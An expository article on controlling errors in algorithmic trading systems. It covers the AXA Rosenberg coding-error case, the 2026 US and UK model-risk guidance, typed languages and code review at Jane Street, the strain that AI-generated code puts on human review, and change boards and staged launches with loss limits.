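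The firm's simulations before the release did not reveal the error, and nobody independent checked the programmers' code. A sensitivity analysis would probably have exposed the error. Doubling the estimated risk of an industry should make the optimiser buy fewer of its shares, but with the error the portfolio would hardly have changed.

In June 2009 an employee comparing the next version of the risk model with the current one found the error and proposed fixing it immediately. The decision fell to Barr Rosenberg, the group's chairman and co-founder, who had written the original model and owned or controlled 21 percent of the group. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg wanted to wait for the next version, told those who knew about the error to keep quiet, and said not to tell the chief investment officer.

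The employee had the expertise to find the error but was working on a project that Rosenberg oversaw. The employee did not have the standing to overrule him, so the error went unfixed.

A team in London, which reported to the chief investment officer, had more independence. It had been testing the model since at least the start of 2009 because clients were complaining about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries. By August it was close to finding the error, and in early September some of Rosenberg's staff admitted that it existed. The team might have found it sooner with full access to the code, which only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees had. Neither definition of effective challenge includes access as a condition, but a reviewer can do little without it.

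The investment committee had the authority to challenge changes to the model but lacked the information to do so. The firm told clients that this committee reviewed and approved such changes, but it rarely met. On 24 September 2009 it authorised the change that corrected the error for portfolios managed in the United States, although some members did not know that there was an error. The board also lacked information. When a director asked about the model's performance in October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

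An employee finally told the chief executive in late November, and clients learned of the error in April 2010. It had affected 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm had to repay that money and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that the firm's assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

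The concealment led to the fraud charges, but the error had gone unnoticed for about 26 months before the employee found it. It then stayed in use for another three to five months, depending on the portfolio. The SEC did not publish monthly losses, but unless most of them came in those last months, the lack of a check before release did more financial damage than the cover-up.

### What changed in 2026

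The 2011 guidance applied to banks of every size, with simpler arrangements for smaller ones. The agencies now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may still matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

The new guidance also has less force. Neither version was law, but the 2011 text described what banks "should" do to meet supervisors' expectations. The agencies now state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that nobody has reviewed an important trading model would therefore have to show why that makes the bank unsafe, and could not just cite the guidance.

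The Federal Reserve now says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This partly continues the 2011 guidance, which already judged independence "by actions and outcomes". But the agencies dropped the earlier sentence saying that, in general, the people who validate a model should not be responsible for developing or using it and should have no stake in the result.

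A bank may also use a model before validation is finished if it adds controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 guidance allowed this too, when a shortage of data or some other limitation made validation unfeasible. The new guidance gives "an urgent business need" as an example of an acceptable reason, which a trading desk could cite at almost any time. The 2011 guidance also mentioned deadlines for finishing a postponed review, but the new guidance does not, so a temporary exception can last as long as the algorithm makes money.

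The agencies no longer expect banks to review every model at least once a year. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk that had guided the OCC's examiners.

### Whether a trading algorithm is a model

The guidance applies only to models, and the 2026 definition is narrower than the old one. A model is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software whose design and use involve no such theory.

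A simple order router might send each child order to the venue with the best displayed price, choosing the lowest fee if prices are equal. Such a router follows fixed rules and estimates nothing, so it is probably not a model, even though a mistake in the fee comparison could misdirect thousands of orders. A more advanced router might estimate from past data how likely each venue is to fill an order. That estimate could count as a model, while the rule that uses it might not.

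A lawyer could object that almost every trading rule has some economic theory behind it. Even splitting a parent order into equal pieces relies on the idea that small orders move the price less than large ones. On that reading, the exclusion would cover very little trading software. A bank can choose whichever reading it prefers, since it will not face criticism for departing from the guidance.

The price forecaster is clearly a model, but validating it may not cover the fixed rules that turn its forecasts into orders. The invented algorithm that bought 18 times too many shares was missing one comparison between two numbers, and even a perfect review of its forecasts would not have found that. AXA Rosenberg's error was also in simple arithmetic, in the code connecting two parts of the system. The 2011 guidance described a model as having input, processing and reporting components, and called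 for validation of all three. A bank that now defines the model as only the forecaster could leave the connecting code unreviewed.

An AI agent that reads the news, decides what to trade and places the orders is outside the guidance. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave banks to choose suitable controls under their existing risk management. Other kinds of AI remain covered, so a neural network that predicts prices is still a model. The footnote also seems to exclude a language model that a forecaster uses to score headlines from −1 to 1, even though its output is a number, like that of any statistical model.

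The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since detailed guidance on AI agents could be out of date within months. But it means that the only part of the supervisors' guidance that describes how to challenge algorithms does not cover the ones whose behaviour is hardest to predict. The OCC said in April 2026 that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded systems.

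### The UK's two statements

The UK's PRA has a separate statement for trading algorithms, SS5/18, *Algorithmic trading* (2018). It applies to the firms the PRA supervises whether or not their algorithms count as models, which largely avoids the problem of defining a model. It also covers currency trades outside the main securities rules.

In this statement the PRA expects a competent team that did not help develop the code to test each algorithm. Under that standard, someone other than AXA Rosenberg's two programmers would have had to test their code. The trading desk, risk management and other control functions must each sign off on the risks relevant to them, in normal conditions and in severe but plausible ones. Risk and control staff must have the authority to challenge algorithmic trading and ultimately restrict it. Article 5 of RTS 6, by contrast, would let the head of the desk authorise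 an algorithm without anyone else's approval.

The PRA also tries to stop developers from avoiding strict review. It expects firms not to split a significant change into smaller ones that each receive a lighter test, and it treats a regional variation of an algorithm as a new algorithm.

SS1/23, the PRA's 2023 principles for managing model risk, is closer to the US guidance. It covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Validators must have separate reporting lines from developers and access to the board. The PRA also expects them to have the right incentives and standing. Whoever approves a model must make sure developers carry out the validators' recommendations.

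Its definition of a model is also broader, because the output need not be a number. The three examples come out differently under each document:

| Algorithm | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | SS1/23 (UK) | SS5/18 (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router with fixed rules | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not a model, but the bank should consider similar review if it is complex and important | Covered |
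| Price forecaster that drives orders | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI agent that trades | Unclear | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |

The UK and the US moved in opposite directions in the same week. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), the PRA expected banks covered by SS1/23 to apply it to their stress-testing models too from 16 April 2026, the day before the US agencies replaced SR 11-7. KPMG (2026), summarising the PRA's priorities for the year, advised banks to prioritise fixing the shortcomings they had found against SS1/23. The two countries differ less on AI. Breeden and Woods, both of the Bank of England, wrote to the Chancellor in April 2026 that most participants in the Bank's discussions saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

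### Weaker review or less paperwork

The best argument for the looser guidance is that validators' time is limited. A bank with 1,000 models and 20 validators who each work 1,800 hours a year would have 36 hours for each model if it divided their time equally. If 800 of the models mattered little and needed only two hours of monitoring each, the other 200 could get 172 hours each, enough to rebuild parts of a model and test them properly. The 2011 guidance already allowed lighter reviews of minor models, but a bank worried about its examiners had reason to produce a full file for every model.

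AXA Rosenberg also shows that a written policy can achieve little if people ignore it. The firm's policy required certain failures costing $25,000 or more to be reported to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. The error cost more than 8,000 times that amount, but the people who knew about it ignored the policy for months.

The same case is some evidence against the idea that rigour matters more than organisational structure. The employee who found the error was rigorous, but Rosenberg could tell that employee to keep quiet. The London team got an admission partly because it reported to someone else. The SEC's settlement also changed the structure by making the head of the research centre report to the group's chief executive and giving employees an anonymous way to report violations.

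The larger risk is that validators will lose influence. Under the old guidance, a validator who wanted to delay a profitable algorithm could warn the head of the desk that an examiner might object. That warning is weaker now, and supervisors might use their remaining power over unsafe practices only after something has gone wrong. A bank whose managers already support their validators will probably lose little, but validators at a bank with a dominant head of trading may have depended on the warning.

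Ending the yearly review of trivial models therefore seems harmless, but dropping the general rule that validators should have no stake in the result does not. It is too soon for evidence from the banks themselves. Supervisors could gather some by asking them how many trading models went live before validation, how long each one ran unvalidated, and how many they changed after validation.

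## Typed languages and code review

AXA Rosenberg's testing team in London was independent enough to challenge the firm's model but did not have full access to the model's code. Access would have helped only if the team could understand the code. Code is reviewable if a competent reader can tell from the text what the program will do. RTS 6 does not require code to be reviewable.

Short code can still be hard to review. A reviewer reading a line that multiplies an order's size by a number called "factor" has to know the value of "factor" when the line runs. If forty other places in the program can change that value, the reviewer has to check all of them.

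### Why Jane Street chose OCaml

Jane Street, a firm that trades with its own money, chose its main programming language partly to make code easier to review. Two of its developers explained the choice in *Caml trading* (Minsky and Weeks, 2008), when the firm had just over 130 employees. Several partners, some with little training in programming, personally read almost every line of code that went into the core trading systems.

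The firm had started with Excel spreadsheets and Visual Basic. Developers copied code from one system to another, so they had to make each correction in several places. The firm then tried C#, a mainstream language, but the partners struggled with inheritance, which allows several versions of the same instruction and made it hard to tell which version a given line would run. In 2005 the firm switched to OCaml, a language from academic research that Minsky had been using there since 2002.

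OCaml programs are concise, with less of the repetition that tempts readers to skim. By default, a value in OCaml doesn't change after the program creates it, so a reader who wants to know what it is usually has to check only one place. Developers can also label the numbers they pass to a function, which prevents them from accidentally swapping two numbers.

The most important feature is the type system. A type specifies what kind of data something is, such as a number, a date or an order. The compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that uses data in a way its type does not allow. Minsky and Weeks describe code review as assembling an informal proof that the code does the right thing. When the compiler checks part of that proof, the reviewer can concentrate on the rest.

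The firm reports that it could change its core trading systems about ten times as fast as it would previously have thought possible, while raising its safety standards. This account has no comparison group. Some of the improvement may have come from the better job applicants OCaml attracted, and the partners, who read almost every line of code, would probably catch many errors in any language. One drawback of OCaml was that developers sometimes wrote less readable code to make it run faster.

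### A type for an order's state

Suppose a program describes each order with three yes-or-no fields: waiting, filled and cancelled. The fields have eight possible combinations, but only three make sense. The other five, such as filled and cancelled together, are errors that could arise anywhere in the program.

An OCaml developer can replace the three fields with one type:

```
type order_state =
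  | Waiting of int
  | Filled
  | Cancelled
```

An order is now in exactly one of three states (waiting, filled or cancelled), and a waiting order includes the whole number of shares it has left to trade. Nobody can write code that creates an order both filled and cancelled, because the type cannot express one. Minsky and Weeks call this principle "make illegal states unrepresentable".

Next, the developer writes a function to calculate how many shares an order might still trade. It returns the number of shares left for a waiting order and zero for a filled one, but the developer forgets about cancelled orders. The compiler reports the missing case by name. OCaml normally only issues a warning, but Jane Street's *What do Haskellers have against exhaustiveness* explains that the firm turns the warning into an error, so the program won't build until a developer handles the case.

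The compiler's check that each function handles every order state is most useful when a program changes. Suppose an exchange starts suspending orders during trading halts, and the developer adds a fourth state, Suspended, with its own number of shares. The compiler will flag the functions that do not handle suspended orders, including old ones that a reviewer reading only the changed lines would not see.

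A developer can accidentally disable the check by ending a function with a catch-all case, such as "for anything else, return zero". The compiler would then accept a function that counts 300 suspended shares as zero, and the algorithm might order them again. *Variants*, a chapter of an OCaml textbook, advises developers to avoid catch-all cases for this reason.

Types might also have prevented AXA Rosenberg's error. If the programmers had given decimals and percentages different types, the compiler would have rejected any code that used one in place of the other. But somebody would have had to think of defining the two types and assign the right one to data from other programs, because a compiler cannot determine whether an incoming 0.04 means 4 percent or 0.04 percent.

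Type checking can't detect a bad trading idea. Suppose an algorithm buys a share whenever its price falls 5 percent below the past month's average, because its designer expects prices to recover. If the company is going bankrupt, the algorithm will keep buying as the price falls towards zero. Each order has a valid state, size and price, so the program compiles. It would also compile if the developer wrote "Buy" but meant "Sell", since both are valid directions for an order. A trader reading the code might spot either mistake, which is a good reason for partners who know the markets to review it alongside programmers.

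### Iron, the firm's review tool

Jane Street reviews and releases code with Iron, a tool it built for the purpose. Its *Scrutinizing your code in style* sets out the review rules for systems that help carry an order to the market. Each change has a seconder, who acts as a co-designer and should approve the change only if willing to defend it to others. Each file also has three assigned reviewers, and the other reviewers start reading only after the seconder has finished.

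The firm originally reviewed only these critical systems. It later decided this was a mistake, because some of the unreviewed code became a mess that developers had to clean up. It now reviews less risky code too, but more lightly. A tool that only displays information to traders still needs a seconder, but seldom has file reviewers. If the firm moves a file to a stricter level, Iron requires the reviewers to read the whole file again.

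Otherwise, Iron is meant to save reviewers from rereading code. Jane Street's *Code review that isn't boring* argues that people are bad at thinking carefully about boring things, and that a change they have mostly read before is very boring. So Iron stores the exact changes each reviewer has approved. If a reviewer approves 200 lines and the developer then alters three of them, Iron shows the reviewer only what changed. In a 2017 talk, Ian Henry of Jane Street explained that this works even after the developer has merged the change with a colleague's work.

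Iron blocks a release until the assigned reviewers have finished and the developers have resolved every comment. The firm also puts configuration files and trading limits through Iron, so only approved people can release a change to a limit. Reviewers see every change to critical code, so nobody has to decide whether a change is material. The firm acknowledges that this takes a lot of skilled people's time.

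Small changes are easier to review, and according to Jane Street's *Ironing out your development style*, most changes are between ten and a few hundred lines long. Developers also write many tests that record what the program did. Reviewers read these records alongside the code, so they do not have to work out all of its behaviour from the code alone. Some companies release unfinished code early but keep it switched off. Jane Street's *Ironing out your release process* rejects this as too dangerous, and old unused code contributed to Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

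Iron cannot fully prevent errors that arise when two people change the program at the same time. Suppose one developer changes a function so that it takes order sizes in lots of 100 shares, and updates every line that calls it. A second developer, working at the same time, adds a new line that calls the function with the number 500, meaning shares. Each change is correct on its own, and the two merge without a conflict in the text, but the program now orders 50,000 shares. Jane Street could rule out such errors completely only by stopping all other releases while somebody reads a change, which would be unworkable. It relies on tests and types to catch them instead, and giving shares and lots separate types would catch the error in this example.

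### Do typed languages have fewer bugs?

The best-known attempt to answer this question with data is *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, by Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014). They studied 1.5 million commits, or recorded changes, from 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They counted a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "error", "bug" or "fix". They then compared the number of bug fixes across languages, after allowing for each project's age, size, number of commits and number of developers.

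Eleven of the languages had significantly more or fewer bug fixes than average. The estimate was about 20 percent fewer for Haskell, a typed language similar to OCaml, and about 26 percent more for C++. But the other factors explained most of the variation between projects, and the researchers described the effect of language as small.

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reran the analysis with the original data and got similar results for ten of the eleven languages. They also found serious problems in the data. Some files counted as TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, dated from years before the language existed. These files were translations of text into other human languages and had the same file ending as TypeScript code.

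The bug-fix labels were also unreliable. Berger and colleagues had ten professional developers check 400 commits, with three people judging each one, and found that 36 percent of the commits labelled as bug fixes did not fix a bug. One was labelled a bug fix only because its description included the word "infix". If that rate held for the whole study, about 200,000 of its 566,000 supposed bug fixes were mislabelled. After correcting for these errors and for the number of languages tested, they found a significant but tiny association for only four languages.

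Three of the original researchers, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), disputed this in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*. They objected that the correction for testing many languages was too strict, and pointed out that they had already fixed the TypeScript error in a 2017 version of their paper. That version found significant associations for nine languages, and by their count the new analysis confirmed seven. Both sides agree that any effect is small and that there may be none. Ray and colleagues had also warned that certain kinds of people might prefer certain languages, so a difference in bugs could come from the programmers, a doubt that also applies to Jane Street's account.

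The study's 17 languages did not include OCaml, and its projects were not trading systems, so it is weak evidence about Jane Street's choice. It is still evidence against expecting a change of language to eliminate most bugs.

In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) tested whether type checking could catch 400 bugs that developers had already fixed in JavaScript projects. JavaScript does not check types before a program runs, but TypeScript and a tool called Flow do. For each bug, the researchers added types to the faulty code and recorded whether the tools reported an error. Each tool caught 15 percent of the bugs.

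That figure leaves out mistakes that a type checker would catch while the developer is still writing, since these never reach the shared code. But the researchers could see how each bug had been fixed when they chose the types, which the original developers could not. If the figure is roughly right for trading code, types would catch 15 of every 100 bugs that get into the shared code, leaving 85 for tests and reviewers.

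### What reviewers find

Reviewers may catch fewer of those 85 than their managers expect. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed Microsoft staff and classified 570 comments from code reviews. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but only 14 percent of the comments were about defects. About twice as many suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read. Reviewers had the most difficulty understanding the change and the reasons for it.

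Counting comments understates the value of review, because one comment that prevents a runaway algorithm is worth more than many about variable names. Developers may also take more care when they know a colleague will read their work. But the results suggest that an approver should not treat a completed code review as strong evidence that no serious bugs remain. They also support Jane Street's emphasis on readability, since a reviewer who can understand a change quickly has more time to look for defects.

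### Formal verification

Formal verification can establish much more than an ordinary type check. A developer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A computer then checks a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, Passmore and Ignatovich (2017) described using their company's software to verify financial systems, including the rules by which trading venues match orders. One property worth proving is that if order A ranks ahead of B, and B ahead of C, then A ranks ahead of C. When the company modelled the published rules of a private trading venue run by the bank UBS, it found that the ranking could violate this property.

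For an execution algorithm, a developer could specify that the shares already bought, plus those in outstanding child orders, must never exceed the parent order. The invented algorithm that bought 18 times too many shares could not have passed, because it lacked the comparison needed for a proof. A proof would still depend on assumptions about the outside world, such as that the exchange reports every trade.

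Writing a complete specification is difficult. An algorithm that never trades would satisfy the specification above. Richard Eisenberg, a language designer at Jane Street, gave a similar example on the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads (*The Future of Programming*, 2023). If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. In trading, the equivalent requirement might be that the algorithm buys the shares whenever somebody offers them at an acceptable price. Even a perfect specification would not show whether buying the shares was a good idea.

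For 25 years, Yaron Minsky told people that Jane Street was not interested in formal methods, apart from special cases such as designing hardware. The main reason was the effort required. In a June 2026 post on the firm's blog, Minsky cites seL4, the core of a secure operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 25 person-years, or about half a person-day per line. At that rate, verifying a 200-line change to a trading algorithm would take 100 person-days, which is impractical for a firm that changes its algorithms every week.

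Minsky changed his mind because of AI agents that write code. These agents make proofs much easier to produce. They also make proofs more useful, because their code is often too complicated and has strange bugs that take people time to find. Jane Street is now building a formal methods team, which Minsky hopes will make proofs as widely useful as types. The post reports no results yet. If the plan succeeds, reviewers could sometimes read a short specification instead of a long program, but an error in the specification would then matter more because fewer people would read the code.

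### When AI writes more code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a company that makes customer support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

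The number of pull requests roughly tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had twice as many to review, and the changes were longer too.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
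| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number without human review grew much faster than the percentage did. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, about 11 had no human review. It later handled about 310, and about 99 of those had none. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

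The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality did not fall sharply. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The measure would be even less reassuring at a trading firm, where a faulty algorithm can lose a lot of money before anyone undoes the change. The study also covers only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools and a public target that encouraged people to approve changes quickly.

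Evidence from AI developers' own public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 percent.

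AI can also help people review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent of developers had used AI to understand a change or guide their review. But 89 percent also checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid, which takes time. The survey does not show that AI review lets people keep up with the volume of code. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

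Minsky argued in a 2026 talk that types, tests and code review matter more now that AI writes code. According to *Now more than ever* (2026), a summary by the software testing company Antithesis, he wants AI to help people understand the code better, not replace them.

If the number of changes tripled, a queue would form under Iron's rules for critical systems, because Iron does not release a change until its reviewers have approved it. The firm could add reviewers or move some files to a lighter level of review. If it did neither, reviewers might start approving changes without reading them, which Iron cannot detect. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. A trading firm could reasonably consider exempting tools that only display information, but not code that can send an order.

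## Change boards, limited launches and rollback

After an algorithm passes its tests and reviews, the firm has to decide how to put it into live trading. A committee can judge the release beforehand and refuse it if it looks dangerous. The firm can also launch the release at a very small size, watch what it does, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Many firms do both. A small launch can expose a fault the committee didn't foresee before it causes large losses.

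### Change boards

A change advisory board is a committee that decides whether and when a technology change may go live. The best data on such boards in finance come from a study that the FCA published in February 2021. It analysed about a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019, and also used questionnaires and workshops. The average firm made around 35,000 changes that year, or 95 a day, according to FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech*. The sample covered financial services in general, so a failed change may have affected a banking app rather than a trading system.

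Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that only 1.6 percent of all changes caused an incident, but this came to 13,767 incidents, 14 percent of which affected customers. Among major changes, meaning those with high risk or impact, the rate was 3.8 percent, or 2,600 incidents. These figures imply that major changes made up about 8 percent of all changes but caused 19 percent of the incidents.

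The boards approved 93 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board refused none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about how effective the boards were. In *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021), the law firm Osborne Clarke went further and described a tendency towards "rubber-stamping".

### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate does not prove that a board is rubber-stamping, because a perfect board would approve 93 percent of proposals if 93 percent were sound. The better test is how many of the faulty proposals it refuses.

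Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and approves 930. If 3.8 percent of the approved changes cause an incident, as in the FCA's data, about 35 of them are faulty. The table compares a board that refuses only faulty changes with one that refuses changes at random.

| | Skilled board | Random board |
|---|---|---|
| Changes refused | 70 | 70 |
| Faulty changes among those refused | 70 | About 3 |
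| Faulty changes approved | About 35 | About 35 |
| Share of all faulty changes stopped | About two-thirds | 7% |

Without the skilled board, the incident rate would have risen from 3.8 percent to about 10.5 percent, while removing the random board would have left it unchanged. The FCA's figures are consistent with either kind of board, because nobody knows what the refused changes would have done.

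A board that refused no changes is harder to defend, but it may still have improved some by attaching conditions, or led developers to withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. A firm could check by recording which changes developers altered or withdrew because of the board. It could also run any refused releases in a simulator, or add a few deliberately faulty proposals to the agenda and count how many the board catches.

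The boards may have been coordinating changes more than challenging them. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports the FCA's suggestion that they act more as "flight control", which would mean mainly keeping changes from interfering with each other. That is useful, because Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services*, note that dependence on other projects was the most consistent threat to a successful change. But the person who signs off a trading algorithm should not assume that a board has effectively challenged it just because the board has scheduled its release.

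Boards also cannot refuse changes they don't know about, and most firms in the study did not track changes made by their suppliers. In 2019, third parties caused 18 percent of the technology failures that firms reported to the FCA, and 22 percent of those came from a change the third party had made. Third-party changes therefore caused about 4 percent of all reported failures.

### Frequent small releases

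The FCA found that firms making small, frequent releases had a higher success rate than firms with longer release cycles. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that most firms changed their core systems only between once a month and once a quarter.

Small releases are probably safer because the cause of a failure is easier to find when there are fewer changes to check. If one change in a release of forty breaks something, the developers have to work out which one it was, and withdrawing the release also removes the 39 changes that worked.

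But the FCA's finding is only a correlation. Moyle and colleagues point out that the firms that released most often also used more cloud computing and relied less on old technology, either of which could explain their better record. Of the firms that released at least weekly, 78 percent had mostly or fully automated the process. If a firm with an old, fragile system began releasing every day, it might break the system more often.

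The study's measure of success also favours small releases. Suppose a firm makes ten changes in one release, and one of them causes an incident. Its failure rate is 100 percent. If it had released the ten changes separately, the faulty one would have caused the same incident, but the failure rate would have been 10 percent. Counting incidents per month would avoid this problem.

Research outside finance supports the same conclusion. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now at Google, surveys people who build and run software and rates their organisations on how often they release, how long a change takes to go live, how often releases fail and how quickly service returns afterwards. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-rated group if a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant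 changes. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed releases. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases, which leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. Speed counts towards the rating, and a board that meets every two weeks will slow releases even if its decisions are excellent. Poor performance could also be the reason for the approvals, since DORA observes that organisations often add them after releases have gone wrong. The data are also self-reported. Deutsche Bank ran the survey internally, and Toby Weston, an engineer there, warns in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* that experienced teams may judge themselves more harshly than inexperienced ones.

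The lack of a link between approval and fewer failures is more troubling for boards, because their main purpose is to prevent failures. Forrester's *The New Change Management* likewise found that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no correlation with the failure rate. But it also found that effective change management was associated with much better availability. The evidence is therefore mostly against sending every change to a board, and we can infer less from it about a board that carefully examines a few dangerous changes.

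DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automatic tests and limits to catch what the colleague misses. For example, a firm can block any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a reviewer has approved it. A trading firm could also block any change that would raise an algorithm's message rate above a threshold.

### Independent approval in EU law

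An EU trading firm could not safely adopt all of that advice. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, also abbreviated DORA, sets technology rules for EU banks, investment firms and trading venues. Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which contains the detailed rules, requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and carry them out. Having another developer on the same team approve a change might satisfy a rule against people approving their own work, but that developer would probably not count as an independent function.

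RTS 6 does not require the person who authorises an algorithm to be independent in this way. Article 17 also covers all software changes, not just substantial updates. The firm must test each change, document its purpose, timeline and expected outcome, and have a procedure for aborting or recovering from it.

For emergency changes, firms need procedures with adequate safeguards, and must document, reassess and approve the change after making it. This is sensible when a fault is losing money every minute, although the later approval may become a formality if the fix has worked. In the FCA's study, 1.5 percent of emergency changes caused incidents, slightly less than the rate for changes in general. The FCA thought people might take more care in an emergency, or that an incident was often already open. If one was already open, staff may not have logged a failed fix as a new incident.

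Article 17 does not require a board, so one independent person could approve each change, and a firm could reserve committee meetings for the difficult ones. Some smaller firms come under simplified rules, which Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces, but they too need a documented procedure for managing changes.

### Starting small

RTS 6 requires firms to limit an algorithm before they launch it. Under Article 8, a firm must set limits in advance on:

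- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the strategy's positions
- the number of venues that receive its orders.

Article 8 sets no maximum for these limits and no timetable for raising them. A firm could formally comply by setting limits so high that the algorithm would never reach them.

The ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review started with pilot trades and expanded in phases. Some documented every stage and kept evidence that senior people had approved it. Others had no formal written procedure, and it was often unclear who was responsible for important parts of the launch. These gaps could matter when somebody wants to raise a limit. A trader may want a higher limit because the pilot made money, but a profit is weak evidence that the algorithm has no faults.

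Low limits put a ceiling on what a faulty algorithm can lose. Suppose a firm launches an algorithm in one share on one venue, with a maximum position of €10,000. It may send up to 200 orders a day, each worth at most €2,000 and priced no more than 2 percent worse than the market. It can lose money because the price moves against its position, or because it trades at bad prices. If the moves against its position add up to no more than 20 percent over the day, then before fees the most it can lose is:

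(€10,000 × 20%) + (200 × €2,000 × 2%) = €2,000 + €8,000 = €10,000

An algorithm can stay within a position limit while buying and selling the same shares all day, losing a little each time.

The firm might then raise the limits in stages, using the same 2 percent and 20 percent throughout:

| Stage | Shares traded | Largest position in each | Largest order | Orders per share per day | Largest possible daily loss |
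|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 | €10,000 | €2,000 | 200 | €10,000 |
| Second | 5 | €50,000 | €5,000 | 500 | €300,000 |
| Third | 20 | €200,000 | €10,000 | 2,000 | €8.8 million |
| Full size | 50 | €500,000 | €20,000 | 5,000 | €105 million |

The possible loss rises more than ten-thousand-fold between the pilot and full size, even though no single limit rises more than fifty-fold, because the limits multiply together. At full size, about 95 percent of that loss comes from trading repeatedly at bad prices. A firm would want an extra safeguard by then, such as a narrower price band or a daily loss limit that switches the algorithm off.

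The ceiling holds only if the limits still work when the algorithm fails. If the algorithm keeps its own count of orders, the fault that makes it send too many may also make it count them wrongly. Many of the ten firms ran their pre-trade controls on a separate internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The firm should decide before the launch what would justify moving to the next stage. It could use the simulation to predict how often the algorithm will cancel orders, what prices it will get and how large its positions will be, then compare these predictions with the pilot's results. The pilot also needs to run long enough for rare faults to appear. If a fault affects one order in 1,000 at random, a day of 200 orders has an 18 percent chance of including at least one faulty order. Over fifteen such days the chance rises to 95 percent, though somebody still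 has to recognise the faulty order.

Moving up a stage may count as a material change, because it can add instruments or venues, and both are on ESMA's list. The simplest solution is for the original sign-off to cover every stage, including its limits and conditions. Any step outside that plan would then need a new sign-off.

An EU firm also has to be careful about calling a pilot a test, because RTS 6 requires most testing to be done away from live systems. The recitals to the European Commission's 2024 rules allow testing in live systems only in exceptional circumstances, with a justification and the required approval. A firm would be safer finishing its tests and obtaining sign-off before the pilot, and treating the pilot as the first stage of deployment.

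### What a small launch cannot show

A pilot's great advantage over a simulation is that it uses the real market and the firm's real systems. DORA notes that serious incidents often come from interactions between components that each seem to be working normally, and that a test environment may never reproduce these interactions. A pilot can expose such problems soon after it starts.

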